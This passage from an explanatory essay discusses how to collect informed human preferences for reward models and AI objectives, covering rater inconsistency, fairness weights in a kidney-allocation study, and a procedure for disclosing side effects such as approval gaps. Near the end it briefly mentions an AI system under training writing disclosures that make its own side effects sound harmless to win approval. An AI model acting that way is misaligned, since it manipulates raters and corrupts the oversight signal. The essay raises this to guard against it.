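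Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. On the difficult questions, they took longer when they gave their less common answer, and they were less consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar priority. Some may have been indifferent between the patients. But who gets the kidney still matters to the patients, so Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating important questions on different days.

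They also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting process, since even models of simulated people who always followed the same rule agreed only 89% of the time. Still, a model trained on one session can poorly predict what the same person will choose next week.

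*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with a similar design, found that 404 people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. AI models made more errors when predicting the choices of people whose answers were less stable. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern. The real rate of instability may be higher, because the analysis excludes those of the 1,410 initial participants who completed fewer than three sessions or failed the attention checks.

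These people learned nothing new about the patients between sessions, so some raters who switch models after seeing the approval gaps might have switched anyway. This is another reason for the lender to use a control group.

Random changes of mind may do limited damage to a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, deliberately corrupted the choices used to train reward models and found that one-sixth to one-third of the choices had to be wrong before the reward signal halved. However, accuracy on the standard check barely changed, so a developer might not notice the damage. Errors that many raters share are more dangerous because they don't cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions systematically change raters' state and, through it, their choices.

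One response is to ignore weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. People were inconsistent when they had found an answer only "slightly better", so the paper used only strong preferences to test its models. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid clearly bad answers. But a lender that discards close calls loses the choices that would show whether a rater's weight is 0.25 or 0.35.

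### When a low weight means people couldn't see

In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) tried to learn what the public considers fair by asking people to rate a real tool. The tool predicts whether a kidney offer will be accepted, to help surgeons avoid wasting donated kidneys. The researchers recruited 85 people and analysed the answers of 75. Each person saw ten donors, each with a table of ten possible recipients. The table listed the recipients' age, race and gender, the tool's prediction and the surgeon's decision. Participants rated the tool's fairness from 1 to 7, overall and separately for age, gender and race.

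The researchers then estimated how much weight each of six definitions of fairness would need in order to explain the ratings. The weights add up to about 1, and the table shows four of them.

| Definition | What should be equal between groups | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality | How often the tool is right | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Predictive equality | How often it predicts acceptance when the surgeon said no | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
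| Statistical parity | How often it predicts acceptance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Equal opportunity | How often it predicts acceptance when the surgeon said yes | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares little about equal opportunity and sees the tool as reasonably fair. Yet the tool did badly on equal opportunity, with scores as far from zero as −0.5 for age and 0.46 for gender, on a scale where 0 is fair and 1 or −1 is completely unfair.

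The participants may have been in the same position as the lender's raters. Nobody told them how the tool scored on any definition, so they had to judge from the tables. In the researchers' example, only one of the ten patients received the kidney, so participants couldn't tell from the table whether the tool treats male and female recipients alike. If people call the tool fair because they overlook a flaw, their answers will be fitted as if they didn't mind the flaw.

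The other weights are also uncertain. Participants rated only one tool, and it looked fair by accuracy equality, predictive equality and calibration (how often its predictions of acceptance are right), so any of these could explain a high rating. A better test would show participants several tools that are fair in different ways, give them the figures and ask them to choose.

### A procedure for informed preferences

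The evidence suggests a procedure that a developer could use before turning people's choices into an objective. In the lender's case, it would work as follows:

1. Ask each rater to choose between models A and B on accuracy alone. Then ask her to guess both approval gaps, say how large a gap would make her change her choice, and name any other side effects she would want to know about.
2. Tell her that the gaps are 20 and 5 points. Show her the accuracy and gap of the current loan officers too, and the best and worst values among all the available models.
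3. Ask her to choose again, and add enough other pairs to estimate her exchange rate. A control group should answer the same questions without learning the real gaps of A and B.
4. Check whether her answers fit together. Someone who prefers B to A has a weight above 0.2, so she should not then accept a 10-point wider gap for one extra point of accuracy. Repeat a few pairs in a different order as well.
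5. Ask again a week or two later, without reminding her of her earlier answers.
6. Report how the raters' weights are distributed before calculating an average.

The rater's guesses and predictions in the first step help separate belief change from weight change. The comparison in the second step matters because people find an unfamiliar number hard to judge alone, and because managers in the hiring and lending experiment by Cowgill and colleagues were much more willing to adopt a biased algorithm once they saw the more biased status quo. The range shows raters what is achievable and keeps them from demanding a gap of zero, which no available model can provide.

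Averaging the raters' weights too early can produce an objective that suits none of them. Suppose 40% of the raters have a weight of 0 and 60% have a weight of 0.5, so the average is 0.3. If the lender can also use model M, which is right 89 times in 100 and has a gap of 10 points, a system with a weight of 0.3 will choose it. But the raters with a weight of 0 prefer A, and those with a weight of 0.5 prefer B. Model M may be a good compromise, but the lender should know that it is no rater's first choice.

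Such divisions are common among people who explore trade-offs with interactive tools. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of job-matching systems, sorted participants into groups with similar priorities. One group cared little about precision (the share of recommended matches that are right) and a lot about specificity (the share of bad matches that the system rejects), while another had the opposite priorities. A single weight may not even fit one person's answers. Luo and colleagues found that most participants in their study of credit decisions used different definitions of fairness for different traits.

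The full procedure is too expensive to use for every comparison that a chatbot learns from. A developer could instead put a few hundred raters through it, then check whether a reward model trained on cheaper comparisons predicts their informed choices. If the model predicts their first choices well but their informed ones badly, the cheaper comparisons are hiding a trade-off that matters.

### Which answer should count?

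The best reason to use people's informed answers is that they rest on true facts. The lender's raters chose A because they believed its gap was no wider than B's. They never accepted a 20-point gap, so a system that treats their choice as acceptance misrepresents them. Similarly, most of the shoppers who regretted their purchases in Liang and colleagues' experiment had wanted an 8K television, or some other feature, all along, so their regret didn't reflect a change in what they wanted.

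This reason is weaker when people's weights change. Suppose a rater correctly guesses that A's gap is 20 points and chooses A, then reads the disclosure and chooses B. She relied on the same facts both times. She may have switched because she thought about the gap more carefully, or only because she had just read about it. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow real changes in moral reasoning but ignore changes caused by tiredness or distraction, and the two often can't be told apart from a record of choices alone.

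*Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends judging an outcome by whether people still endorse it later, on reflection. That would help with a rater whose concern about the gap fades overnight. But the answer depends on when the developer asks, and a later answer isn't always more thoughtful. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants began to ignore some of the facts, which may be an example of this. A delayed answer deserves more weight if the rater remembers the facts and can explain why she changed her mind.

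The main objection to informed answers is that whoever writes the disclosure can steer them. The lender could describe the same gap as "50 approvals in 100 compared with 30" or as "a model that rejects most minority applicants", and the second description would probably move more people to B. People may also be easy to steer because they don't hold their preferences firmly. In an experiment, Wu had people compare unfamiliar texts and secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This is a good reason not to assume that every answer reflects a settled opinion, although it doesn't prove that the participants would adopt the opposite preference, and people may have firmer views about discrimination than about unfamiliar texts.

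Going back to uninformed answers wouldn't remove this influence, because showing the raters accuracy and leaving out the gap was also a choice, and it steered all of them to A. Since every display favours some considerations over others, the developer should measure how much the display changes raters' answers. It could ask supporters and critics of model A to write separate disclosures with the same figures, then randomly assign raters to read one or the other. The AI system under training should not write any of the disclosures, since it could learn to win approval by making its own side effects sound harmless.

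Models A and B are tied at a weight of 0.2. If the average weight is 0.25 with one disclosure and 0.35 with the other, the wording affects the answers, but both groups favour B, so the lender can use the informed answers to choose between the models. If the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, the choice depends on who wrote the disclosure. Averaging them would give 0.2, a tie, so the lender's managers would have to make the decision themselves and explain it.
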